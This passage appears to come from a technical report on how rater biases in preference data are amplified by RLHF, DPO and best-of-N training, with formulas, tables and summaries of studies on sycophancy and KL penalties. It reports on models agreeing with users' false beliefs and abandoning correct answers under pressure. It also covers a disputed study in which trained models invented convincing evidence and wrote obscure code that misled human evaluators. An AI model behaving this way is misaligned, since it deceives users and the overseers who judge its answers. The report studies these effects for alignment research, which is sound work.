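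A judge's instructions can add to its bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring rubrics for values they had selected as likely to encourage sycophancy. They did not mention agreement in the request, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

### A bias that no single pair reveals

Preference data can also transmit sycophancy even when the preferred answers are no more agreeable than the rejected ones. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found this in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model. They asked it 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly and objected to each answer. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after.

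Half of the DPO data came from Olmo 3, which paired answers from a large Qwen3 model with answers from a small one. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed.

An audit of the full dataset would have predicted the opposite. About 6% of preferred answers and about 6% of rejected answers agreed with a stance in the prompt. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, raters preferred it 10.6% of the time (log-odds −2.1).

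Of the two Qwen3 models that wrote the answers, the larger gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the logarithm of this ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. Filtering out as many as 60,000 suspicious preference pairs did not fix the sycophancy, which suggests that many pairs each contributed a little to it.

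The audit and the test measured somewhat different behaviors, since endorsing a false premise differs from abandoning a correct answer under pressure. Blank and colleagues also tested only one kind of sycophancy, in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Still, their result gives teams a reason to test the models that write the answers, in addition to auditing the labels.

### Could working conditions bias raters?

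Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress may lead raters to favor immediate emotional validation. They have no data from raters and rely instead on reports of psychological strain among content moderators, who often work for the same kinds of contractors.

A modest effect of rater strain could enter the reward. In their example, 20% of labels come from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing a validating answer by 15 percentage points. The overall win rate of validating answers then rises from 50% to 53%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12.

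Shared conditions would also make the bias harder to measure. If each group has n raters whose judgments have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. For example, 1,000 raters who each give one label, in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The standard error of a win rate near 50% is then about 7 points, more than twice the 3-point shift.

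The proposed audit would give models 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests and borderline safety cases, and measure how quickly and how strongly the answers validate the user. The hypothesis predicts a difference concentrated on the distressing prompts. But deliberate design or other training data could also produce this pattern, so attributing it to raters would require their work histories or a controlled experiment.

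### Why preference data cannot separate bias from taste

Even unlimited preference data can't reveal how much of a preference is bias. Let q be an answer's true quality, f the amount of some feature and b the raters' bias toward it, so that

log-odds of preferring A to B = [q(A) − q(B)] + b[f(A) − f(B)]

Adding c × f to the quality of every answer and subtracting c from b leaves every predicted choice the same, because the two changes cancel. A 60% win rate for longer answers could therefore mean that length adds nothing to quality and the bias is 0.41, or that length adds 0.41 to quality and there is no bias. More labels make the estimate of the total more precise but don't show how much of it is bias.

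Every method of measuring bias needs an assumption or evidence from outside the preference data. Using matched pairs usually means assuming that the feature changed between the two answers adds nothing to quality. That is reasonable for empty padding but less so for lists, which can make an answer easier to use.

Comparing ordinary raters with experts is another way to measure length bias. If experts choose the longer answer 53% of the time and ordinary raters choose it 60% of the time, the estimated bias in log-odds is 0.41 − 0.12 = 0.29. This works only if the experts don't share the bias. Both groups must also be equally consistent, because random errors pull log-odds toward zero.

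A vote also doesn't show the reason behind it. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site for comparing language models, notes that stylistic bias is hard to separate from genuine preference. Some users may not read both answers carefully and may choose by length, tone or formatting. A vote for an answer with lists could come from someone who finds lists useful or from someone who only skimmed the page.

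Pooled data hide disagreement between raters. A 60% win rate for long answers could come from raters who each mildly prefer them, or from a group in which 60% always prefer long answers and 40% always prefer short ones. Telling these apart requires rater IDs and several labels from each rater. Halpern and colleagues add that standard reward learning favors broadly acceptable answers over ones that divide raters, which can give bland answers an advantage. A model may therefore become bland because of how the labels are combined, even if few raters value blandness.

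### When does a preference count as a bias?

If raters are providing evidence about quality, a preference is an error when it leads away from the truth, such as when a rater chooses a confident false answer over a hesitant correct one. Coyne argues that developers should then select raters for their knowledge of the subject. But raters can also provide evidence about what a community believes or finds offensive. In that case, a tendency they share with the community is part of what the developer wants to learn.

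Correcting a liking for lists or warmth would overrule raters who have authority over the model's behavior, but Coyne argues that raters have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to give them a say. A pool of contractors chosen for convenience would not qualify. The contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment suggests that the choice of raters can change the result considerably.

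Coyne recommends dividing the labeling task into separate questions and giving raters a suitable role in each. A developer could ask qualified people whether an answer is true and a representative group which style they prefer. The developer would then count agreement with a false claim as an error but could accept a preference for lists. Most preference datasets instead record a single choice between two answers, so the developer has to guess how much the choice depended on accuracy and how much on style.

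## How does a rater bias grow as training gets stronger?

A rater bias adds a fixed amount to the reward of some answers. How much this changes the trained model depends on the tilt, 1/β, and on how often the reference model already gave such answers. Shapira and colleagues derived this relationship for sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief. Their β is the tilt itself, so it appears as 1/β in the formulas here.

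### From a reward gap to a change in behavior

Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let g equal 1 for an answer that agrees with the belief and 0 for one that corrects it, so that the average of g is the share of answers that agree. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and divides by Z, the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers. If E also stands for an average over those answers, the share that agree after training is

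E[g × exp(r/β)] / Z

Subtracting the starting share, E[g], leaves a covariance:

change in agreement = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

Agreement therefore rises when agreeing answers have a larger average weight, exp(r/β), than correcting ones. Let a be the starting share of agreeing answers, M₁ their average weight and M₀ the average weight of correcting answers. The formula becomes

change in agreement = a(1 − a)(M₁ − M₀) / Z

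Put another way, training multiplies the odds of agreement by M₁/M₀.

For example, suppose that 30% of the reference model's answers agree with the user and that these answers score 0.5 higher than the rest. Raters who choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time would produce this gap. The odds of agreement start at 3 to 7, and training multiplies them by exp(0.5/β). Agreement rises to 41% at a tilt of 1, 76% at a tilt of 4 and 98% at a tilt of 10. The table applies the same gap to other starting shares.

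| Starting share | Tilt 1 (β = 1) | Tilt 4 (β = 0.25) | Tilt 10 (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 13% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 6.9% | 60% |
| 30% | 41% | 76% | 98% |
| 90% | 94% | 99% | 99.9% |

At a tilt of 1, the share rises by 11 points from 30% but by less than 1 point from 1%. The difference comes from the factor a(1 − a), which is close to zero when the reference model almost always or almost never agrees. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model is largely protected from amplification if it is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes. This protection can fail under strong training. In the table, a starting share of 1% becomes 60% at a tilt of 10.

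### Amplification begins with the first step

When the tilt is small, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change in agreement is approximately

a(1 − a) × (mean reward gap) / β

The mean reward gap is the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers. In the example, at a tilt of 1, the formula gives an increase of 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105, which raises the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 40.5%. The exact figure is 41.4%. At a tilt of 10, the formula would give a share of 135%, so it works only for weak training.

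If the gap is positive, even the smallest tilt raises agreement. With over-optimization, by contrast, the gold reward improves for a while before it peaks. A team can decide how much extra agreement to accept, but the bias has some effect at every training strength. Raising β only makes the increase smaller, whereas a suitable penalty on agreement, which Shapira and colleagues also derive, could cancel it.

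Best-of-N multiplies the probability of an answer by N × U^(N−1), where U is the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher. Only the ranking of answers matters, so a tiny score gap can have a large effect if it is consistent. If every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, best-of-N returns a correction only when all N samples are corrections. If the reference model agrees 30% of the time, agreement rises to 51% at N = 2, 76% at N = 4 and 94% at N = 8, whether the gap is 0.5 or 0.05. With a KL penalty and a tilt of 4, a gap of 0.05 would raise agreement only to 34%. In practice, answers also differ in other qualities, so a small gap rarely decides which one ranks first.

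### Rare high-scoring answers can reverse the effect

Under strong training, a few excellent answers can outweigh all the others because the weight exp(r/β) grows so quickly with the reward. The mean gap therefore doesn't determine what happens in that case.

Shapira and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt on which every agreeing answer scores 1, while correcting answers usually score 0 but occasionally score much higher. Suppose 1% of the corrections score 3 and the rest score 0. Corrections then average 0.03, so the mean gap strongly favors agreement. The middle column of the table shows the share of agreeing answers, starting from 30%. The last column swaps the two groups' scores, so every correction scores 1 and 1% of agreeing answers score 3.

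| Tilt | A few excellent corrections | A few excellent agreeing answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 49% | 16% |
| 2 | 39% | 23% |
| 3 | 9% | 64% |
| 4 | 1% | 93% |

Whether agreement rises or falls as training gets slightly stronger depends on the gap in average score between agreeing answers and corrections, among the answers the model currently gives. In the middle column, training gradually replaces ordinary corrections with excellent ones. By a tilt of 1.3, excellent ones make up a third of all corrections, up from 1%, and corrections score as well on average as agreeing answers. Agreement peaks there, at 51%, and then falls.

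The last column is more worrying because a team that tested its model after gentle training would see agreement fall to 16% and might conclude that its labels discourage sycophancy, when the same labels would produce 93% agreement at a tilt of 4.

### How the gap arises from raters' choices

The reward gap comes from mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Comparing two agreeing answers can show which is better written, but not how much raters value agreement over correction.

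If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters poorly, the reward gap can even have the opposite sign to their bias. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which no set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices. The raters' average log-odds favor agreement by 0.32, yet the best-fitting reward favors correction by 0.07. An estimate of rater bias can therefore mislead a team about which kind of answer its reward model favors, unless the team also checks the model's scores.

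### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues measured reward gaps on factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or objects to the model's first one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

Answers that agreed with the user had the higher mean score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size. It was slightly higher when the user objected to an answer than when the user suggested one.

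In a second language model, increasing N in best-of-N sampling raised sycophancy on the prompts with a positive gap and lowered it on the rest, as the theory predicts. This model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before, but comparing only two checkpoints doesn't show how sycophancy grows with training strength.

The two sets of instructions may have changed the style of the answers as well as their position. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or emotional tone, so part of the measured gap may come from a preference for encouraging language. The best-of-N result shows that the gap predicts the direction of change, whatever causes the gap.

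An average can hide most of the change because the gap differs between prompts. Suppose agreement starts at 30% on every prompt, and the gap is +0.5 on 35% of prompts and −0.5 on the rest. Average agreement falls to 28% at a tilt of 1, returns to 30% at a tilt of 4 and reaches 35% at a tilt of 10. By then, agreement on the prompts with a +0.5 gap has risen from 30% to 98%.

### Does more preference training always raise sycophancy?

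Early experiments did not show sycophancy rising steadily with more RLHF. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026).

Sharma and colleagues found that the effect of stronger training depended on the behavior and the method. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model increasingly adjusted its feedback to what users said they liked and became more likely to repeat a user's mistake about who had written a poem. But when the researchers used Claude 2's preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, picking from more answers made repeating the user's mistake less common and reduced the influence of users'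 beliefs on factual answers.

A reward that sometimes favors agreement can still lower sycophancy overall if it favors the truth more often. In another test, Sharma and colleagues sampled 4,096 answers from a model instructed to agree with misconceptions, and kept the one the preference model scored highest. This reduced sycophancy, but about 75% of the answers selected for the hardest misconceptions were still sycophantic. With an ideal judge that always preferred the truth, about 25% would have been.

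Sycophancy was also present before Claude 2's reinforcement learning began. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each training stage contributes to sycophancy in three open models. The table gives the models' sycophancy scores, in percent, before and after the preference stage, which used DPO or a related method.

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | Olmo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
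|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Matching the user's opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Flattery and indirectness in advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

The preference stage raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy comes mainly from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. However, they note that other language models wrote much of the fine-tuning data. Those models had already gone through preference training and may have passed on sycophancy acquired there.

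These results are compatible with amplification, in which earlier stages set the starting share and preference training multiplies the odds. Near the top of the scale, a large change in odds looks small in percentage points. For example, Tülu 3's rise from 84.8% to 92.0% on opinions is only 7.2 points, but it doubles the odds of agreement. The comparisons use one finished recipe per model, so they don't show what a larger or smaller β would have done.

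Blank and colleagues measured a much larger increase in Olmo 3, which abandoned correct answers 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after. The odds rose by a factor of about 3.5, compared with 1.15 in the corresponding test by Yang and colleagues. The tests used different questions and challenged the model in different ways, which may explain some of the gap.

Blank and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers alone, which raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. Six methods that contrast preferred and rejected answers matched or exceeded DPO's sycophancy rate. Much of the effect therefore came from the contrast between the answers.

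The choice of test matters because sycophancy covers several behaviors. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five families of open models on multiple-choice questions. Every pretrained model already gave weight to a claim placed in the prompt, and more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. But when the user objected to an answer, pretrained models mostly kept it, while every model with further training dropped it more often.

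Yao and colleagues add that how often a model changes its answer depends on both the influence of the user's claim and the model's initial confidence. Suppose a model favors its own answer by 2 in log-odds and the user's claim shifts it by 3, so the model changes its answer. If further training raises the initial lead to 5 and the shift to 4, the model keeps its answer, even though the claim now has more influence. A falling rate of changed answers therefore doesn't prove that a model has become less responsive to what users want to hear.

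### Can training teach a model to persuade its raters?

Raters who can't check an answer may reward persuasive writing rather than accuracy. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that PPO made wrong answers more convincing. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. The researchers paid 35 people to judge the story answers, with 3 minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with 10 minutes for each.

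Two experiments used stories, one with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other with a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. A third experiment, on programming, rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. Human approval rose in all three experiments, while correctness barely improved.

| Experiment | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before PPO | After PPO |
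|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the story model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote.

Later work has weakened this evidence. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports that the original code cut the stories off so early that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

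Chandna and colleagues first used the general reward to reproduce the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then supplied the full stories, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they restored the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing information therefore explains why the model learned so little, but does not fully explain the original result.

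Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, rerun the task-specific reward or retrain the programming model, but they found that the code also cut off about a third of the programming prompts. Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that these experiments show how strongly it affects ordinary RLHF.

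The dispute fits the amplification formulas. If a reward contains no information about correctness, correct and incorrect answers have the same average score, and stronger training can amplify only other features, such as persuasiveness. If the reward does contain that information, the same amount of training can raise accuracy substantially. The effect of stronger training on honesty therefore depends heavily on how much raters can check.

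### Honest disagreement becomes near-unanimity

Strong training also exaggerates majority preferences when nobody is biased or mistaken. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show that if a share s of raters prefers one of two answers, the trained model's odds of giving it are

starting odds × [s/(1 − s)]^(1/β)

Training therefore amplifies an honest 60/40 split in raters' views just as it amplifies a 60% preference for flattery. If the model is equally likely to express either view before training, it expresses the majority view 98% of the time after training at β = 0.1.

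| Split among raters | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% to 49% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% to 40% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% to 20% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Slocum and colleagues report that published values of β are typically between 0.01 and 0.1. At the lower end of that range, a nearly even split becomes almost unanimous. Real runs may shift the split much less than this, but they shift it in the same direction.

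The effect extends beyond opinions. If raters slightly prefer one of two synonyms, a strongly trained model will use the preferred one almost every time. When Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for short stories about a doctor, it often gave the doctor the same name. Loss of variety can also hurt problem-solving. If 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use one method, a model that always uses that method will keep failing on problems that need a different one.

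Exaggerating the majority view can help when disagreement comes from label noise. If a question has one right answer and 40% of the labels are random mistakes, a model that follows the majority 98% of the time is better than one that reproduces the mistakes. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and that much of this disagreement is probably random.

Correcting a rater bias would not preserve an honest minority view, because there is no error to remove. Slocum and colleagues instead split the KL penalty into two parts with separate weights. One part rewards variety, and the other favors answers that were likely under the reference model. With a weight of 1 on variety, the trained model can match the raters' 60/40 split if it started out evenly divided. In their experiments, a setting between this one and the ordinary KL penalty worked best, because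 too much weight on variety lowered answer quality.

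## Should an estimate of rater bias change the settings?

An estimate of rater bias is a good reason for weaker training mainly when the team can't remove the bias from the labels or the reward. Weaker training slows the growth of every error in the reward, including unmeasured ones, but it also slows useful learning. The closest experiment to a direct test varied label reliability, but it did not measure a bias and then choose settings to match.

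### DPO with reliable and unreliable labels

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, used small language models in place of unreliable people. They trained a small model on the correct answers to half of a dataset and had it write answers for the other half, many of which were wrong. A second version of the small model learned to pick the better of two answers and supplied the preference labels. They then fine-tuned a larger model on the flawed answers and trained it on the labels with DPO. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely, and the models had 2, 7 and 70 billion parameters.

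Ye and colleagues tested how the best KL coefficient (β) depends on the source of the labels. They compared three sources: a small model, an oracle that checked answers against the correct ones, and an equal mix of the two. With oracle labels, smaller values of β consistently gave better results. Small values did more harm as the labels got worse, and with the small model's labels, only a narrow range of fairly large values improved the model being trained.

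A large β also limited how much the larger model could improve. The model had copied mistakes from the flawed answers, and correcting them required big changes. With oracle labels, the runs that moved further from the starting model gained more accuracy. With unreliable labels, a β high enough to prevent over-optimization also blocked most of the correction.

The table shows percentage accuracy on mathematics problems when a 2-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one. cDPO and rDPO are versions of DPO that adjust the loss for randomly flipped labels. Label refinement is the researchers' alternative to DPO.

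| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| IPO | 36.0 | 35.7 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| cDPO | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |
| rDPO | 35.7 | 34.9 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| Label refinement | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

Every version of DPO ended below its first-round score. The choice of labels mattered more than the choice of loss. These DPO runs used only the 15% of labels the small model was most confident about. With all the labels, first-round accuracy was 32% instead of 36%.

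Ye and colleagues describe the small model's mistakes as systematic, which may be why adjusting for random flips helped so little. But the mistakes came from poor reasoning, not from a bias toward a feature such as length, so there was no known bias to subtract. The experiment supports a larger β when labels are unreliable in ways a team can't describe, but it doesn't show how much to raise β for a measured bias of a given size.

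### Repairing the training data instead

Iterative label refinement uses the comparisons to improve the example answers, then trains the model on those. Each round has four steps:

1. Split the example answers into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers to the prompts in the half it did not see. On prompts it had seen, it would tend to repeat the mistakes it had learned.
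3. Ask the labeler to compare each new answer with the existing one, and replace the old answer if the labeler prefers the new one. Ye and colleagues replaced at most 15% of the answers per round.
4. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on the updated set.

Because each round starts from the pretrained model, this method has no KL penalty to tune. After one round, its models had moved much further from the first fine-tuned model than the DPO models had, yet they were more accurate. A large KL divergence is therefore not harmful in itself.

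The comparisons were essential, since performance fell on every task when Ye and colleagues replaced the same share of answers without asking the labeler. Letting DPO compare the model's new answers with the original examples, as label refinement does, barely improved on standard DPO.

Label refinement would still pass on a bias that raters share, although perhaps more slowly. Suppose half the example answers flatter the user, half the proposed replacements do too, and raters choose the flattering answer 60% of the time when only one of the two flatters. With no limit on replacements, the share of flattering examples rises to 55% after one round. If each new model flatters as often as its examples do, the share reaches 69% after four rounds. With the same 60% preference, DPO at a β of 0.1 would in theory raise the share to 98%. Ye and colleagues did not test a bias of this kind.

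### Ratings from people in a hurry

Ye and colleagues also recruited online workers and gave them one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and 30 seconds to a minute to make each comparison. One worker explained "random forest", a machine learning method, as a forest missing from maps. During label refinement, another worker replaced that answer with a model's correct explanation.

The researchers used these answers and comparisons to train a 70-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4o as the judge. They tried several values of β, including 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, and 0.1 worked best in the first round of DPO. The model improved slowly with larger values, and with smaller ones it improved quickly but soon leveled off. Label refinement kept improving the model over both rounds.

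These results looked most like the earlier runs with flawed example answers but reliable comparisons. Ye and colleagues conclude that even hurried people could usually tell which answer was better, so rushed raters don't necessarily require a much larger β. However, the runs at other values of β reused second-round comparisons from a model trained at β = 0.1, which may have put those runs at a disadvantage. GPT-4o could also share some of the workers' preferences.

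### The best penalty depends on the reward model

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern with PPO. The researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter model against two reward models, one with 13 billion parameters and the other with 70 billion. Both reward models had learned from the same 61,000 preference pairs, labeled by GPT-4. The researchers tried KL coefficients of 0.01, 0.025, 0.0325 and 0.05, and chose 0.05 for the smaller reward model and 0.0325 for the larger one. Lower values caused large drops in overall performance with the smaller reward model but did less harm with the larger one.

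This fits the idea that a better proxy allows stronger training, but the two coefficients don't measure the difference exactly because Ivison and colleagues did not put the rewards on a common scale. If the larger model's scores covered a 35% narrower range, the two settings would produce the same training strength.

The best β also depended on the test. AlpacaEval 2 scores were highest at the lowest β, even though mathematics scores fell there. Ivison and colleagues point out that GPT-4 both labeled the training data and judged this benchmark. A team that chose β by AlpacaEval 2 alone would have trained much harder than the other tests justified.

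Choosing the number of training steps posed the same problem. When Ivison and colleagues trained for three passes through the prompts, AlpacaEval 2 scores kept rising, but scores on mathematics problems peaked after one pass and scores on instructions with checkable requirements peaked after half a pass.

Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, studied a similar question without any further training. Their method samples up to 128 answers and picks the one with the highest value of

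proxy reward + weight × average similarity to the other samples

An unusual answer therefore needs a higher reward to be chosen. A weight of zero gives ordinary best-of-N, and a larger weight keeps the choice closer to the model's typical answers. The table shows the best weight for three proxies on three sets of prompts, along with each proxy's rank correlation with a gold reward model on the first set.

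| Proxy | Correlation with gold | AlpacaFarm | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP-Large | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2 |
| SHP-XL | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 |
| OASST | 0.40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The method beat ordinary best-of-N in most settings, so some restraint helped when the proxy was weak. But a proxy's accuracy was not enough to predict the best weight. The proxy with the highest correlation needed the largest weight, the highest value tested. Differences in reward scale may explain this, because the same weight has less effect when a proxy's scores are widely spread. For SHP-Large, the best weight also varied 40-fold between sets of prompts.

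Jinnai and colleagues tested settings directly and found that about 10 example prompts were enough to choose a weight that beat ordinary best-of-N. A similar search over KL coefficients takes much more compute, because each value requires its own training run.

### Can a formula turn accuracy into a penalty?

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derived a penalty from the correlation r between the proxy reward and the true reward. They measure r on the reference model's answers and prove that

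true gain / σ(true) ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ(proxy) − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here each gain is relative to the reference model, and each σ is a standard deviation over that model's answers. The χ² divergence is the average of p(y)/p₀(y) − 1 over the trained model's answers. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so χ² grows much faster when the trained model often gives answers that the reference model rarely gives.

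The proof begins by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Subtracting r times the true reward from the proxy leaves an error with variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving from the reference model to the trained one can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The error can therefore account for at most √((1 − r²) × χ²) of the proxy gain. The rest equals r times the true gain, and dividing by r gives the bound.

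To make the bound as high as possible, a team would maximize

proxy reward − λ√χ², with λ = σ(proxy) × √(1 − r²)

At a correlation of 0.5, λ is 0.87 times the standard deviation of the proxy reward. At 0.9 it is 0.44 times, and at 1 the penalty disappears.

This is close to a rule for setting training strength from a proxy's errors, but it doesn't set β. Laidlaw and colleagues say the theory gives less guidance on the coefficient for a KL penalty. Even with their own penalty, the bound may protect against ending up worse than the reference model but not ensure any improvement over it.

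The language model experiment used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty.

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty | 16.94 |

Having a penalty mattered far more than the choice of penalty. The two penalties differed by 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues also searched over many coefficients instead of calculating λ from r, so the experiment doesn't show that their formula picks the best value.

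The correlation also doesn't distinguish noise from bias. Random scoring errors and raters' liking for flattery could each produce a correlation of 0.9, and the formula would give the same penalty in both cases. Yet independent, normally distributed noise never makes further optimization harmful. To calculate the correlation, a team needs a measure of true quality. If the same biased raters supply it, the correlation will look too high and the penalty will be too small.

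Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analyzed a softer form of best-of-N. The system samples N answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(tilt × proxy reward). A tilt of zero gives a random sample, and an infinite tilt gives ordinary best-of-N. When N is very large, they prove that

shortfall ≤ √ε × (√C₁ + √C₂) + log(C₂)/tilt

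The shortfall is how far the average true reward falls below the best possible. ε is an average of the proxy's squared error that gives more weight to large errors as the tilt rises. C₁ is 1 divided by the reference model's probability of giving an answer with the highest proxy reward, and C₂ is the same for the true reward.

As the tilt rises, the first term grows because the proxy's largest errors get more weight, while the second term shrinks. The bound can therefore be lowest at a moderate tilt. If the proxy is exact, ε is zero and the strongest tilt gives the lowest bound.

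The bound is too loose to give a useful number. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, √ε is 0.1, and the reference model gives a top answer once in 1,000 samples under either reward. The first term alone is then 6.3, although the true shortfall can't exceed 1.

Aminian and colleagues tested the method with a 1-billion-parameter model and prompts that probe for unsafe answers. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-N got worse at large N, and softer selection reduced the decline.

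### An illustration of the trade-off

A simple model, invented for this report, illustrates what a team would need to know to calculate the best tilt. Let quality q and a feature f, such as length, be independent and normally distributed across the reference model's answers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy reward is q + κf, where κ is the strength of the bias.

For normal distributions, a tilt of t raises average quality by t and the average of the feature by κt. If the harm equals half the square of the shift in the feature, then

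net benefit = t − κ²t²/2

The slope is 1 − κ²t, so the best tilt is 1/κ².

| Tilt | Net benefit, κ = 1 | Net benefit, κ = 0.5 | Net benefit, κ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.98 |
| 4 | −4 | 2 | 3.92 |
| 8 | −24 | 0 | 7.68 |
| Best tilt | 1 | 4 | 100 |

Doubling the bias κ from 0.5 to 1 cuts the best tilt from 4 to 1. If a correction reduces κ from 0.5 to 0.1, the net benefit nearly doubles even if the tilt stays at 4. The best tilt then rises to 100, but that is not a practical setting because it would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats, and other errors would cause problems long before that point.

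With several independent biased features, the best tilt is 1 divided by the sum of their squared κ values. Suppose a team has measured one bias of 0.5 and missed another of the same size. The best tilt is then 2, and reducing the measured bias to 0.1 raises it only to 3.8. Unmeasured biases can therefore limit training strength even when the measured bias is almost fully corrected.

Uncertainty about κ is also a reason to choose a smaller tilt. If the estimate of κ is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.25, the expected value of κ² rises from 0.25 to about 0.31, and the best tilt falls from 4 to 3.2. Underestimating the bias is worse than overestimating it. A team that sets the tilt from an estimate 30% too low loses the entire benefit, while a team whose estimate is 30% too high keeps 83% of it.

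The team also needs the scale of the reward to turn the tilt into a KL coefficient, β. Suppose one standard deviation of quality adds 0.8 to raters' log-odds and one standard deviation of the feature adds 0.4. Then κ is 0.5, the reward is 0.8 × (q + 0.5f), and a tilt of 4 requires a β of 0.8/4 = 0.2. The team can't find β from the 0.4 log-odds bias alone, because κ compares the bias with the effect of quality.

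The result also depends on how harm grows with the shift. If each unit of shift does the same amount of harm, h, the net benefit is t(1 − hκ), a straight line with no peak. With κ = 0.5 and h = 1, every increase in tilt raises the net benefit. If h is 3 instead, every increase lowers it, and it would be better not to train at all.

The harm from longer answers plausibly grows faster than the shift, since a few extra sentences matter little but several extra pages make an answer hard to use. For agreement with false claims, the growth may be closer to linear, because each additional false answer could do about as much harm as the last. If so, a bias estimate would not be a reason to choose a moderate training strength.

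### What weaker training gives up

A team can easily weaken training by raising β, stopping earlier or releasing a saved checkpoint, without deciding how much of a preference is bias. Weaker training also limits the effect of biases that nobody has measured. A mistaken bias correction could penalize something useful, such as the extra detail in a long answer, whereas weaker training mainly gives up some improvement.

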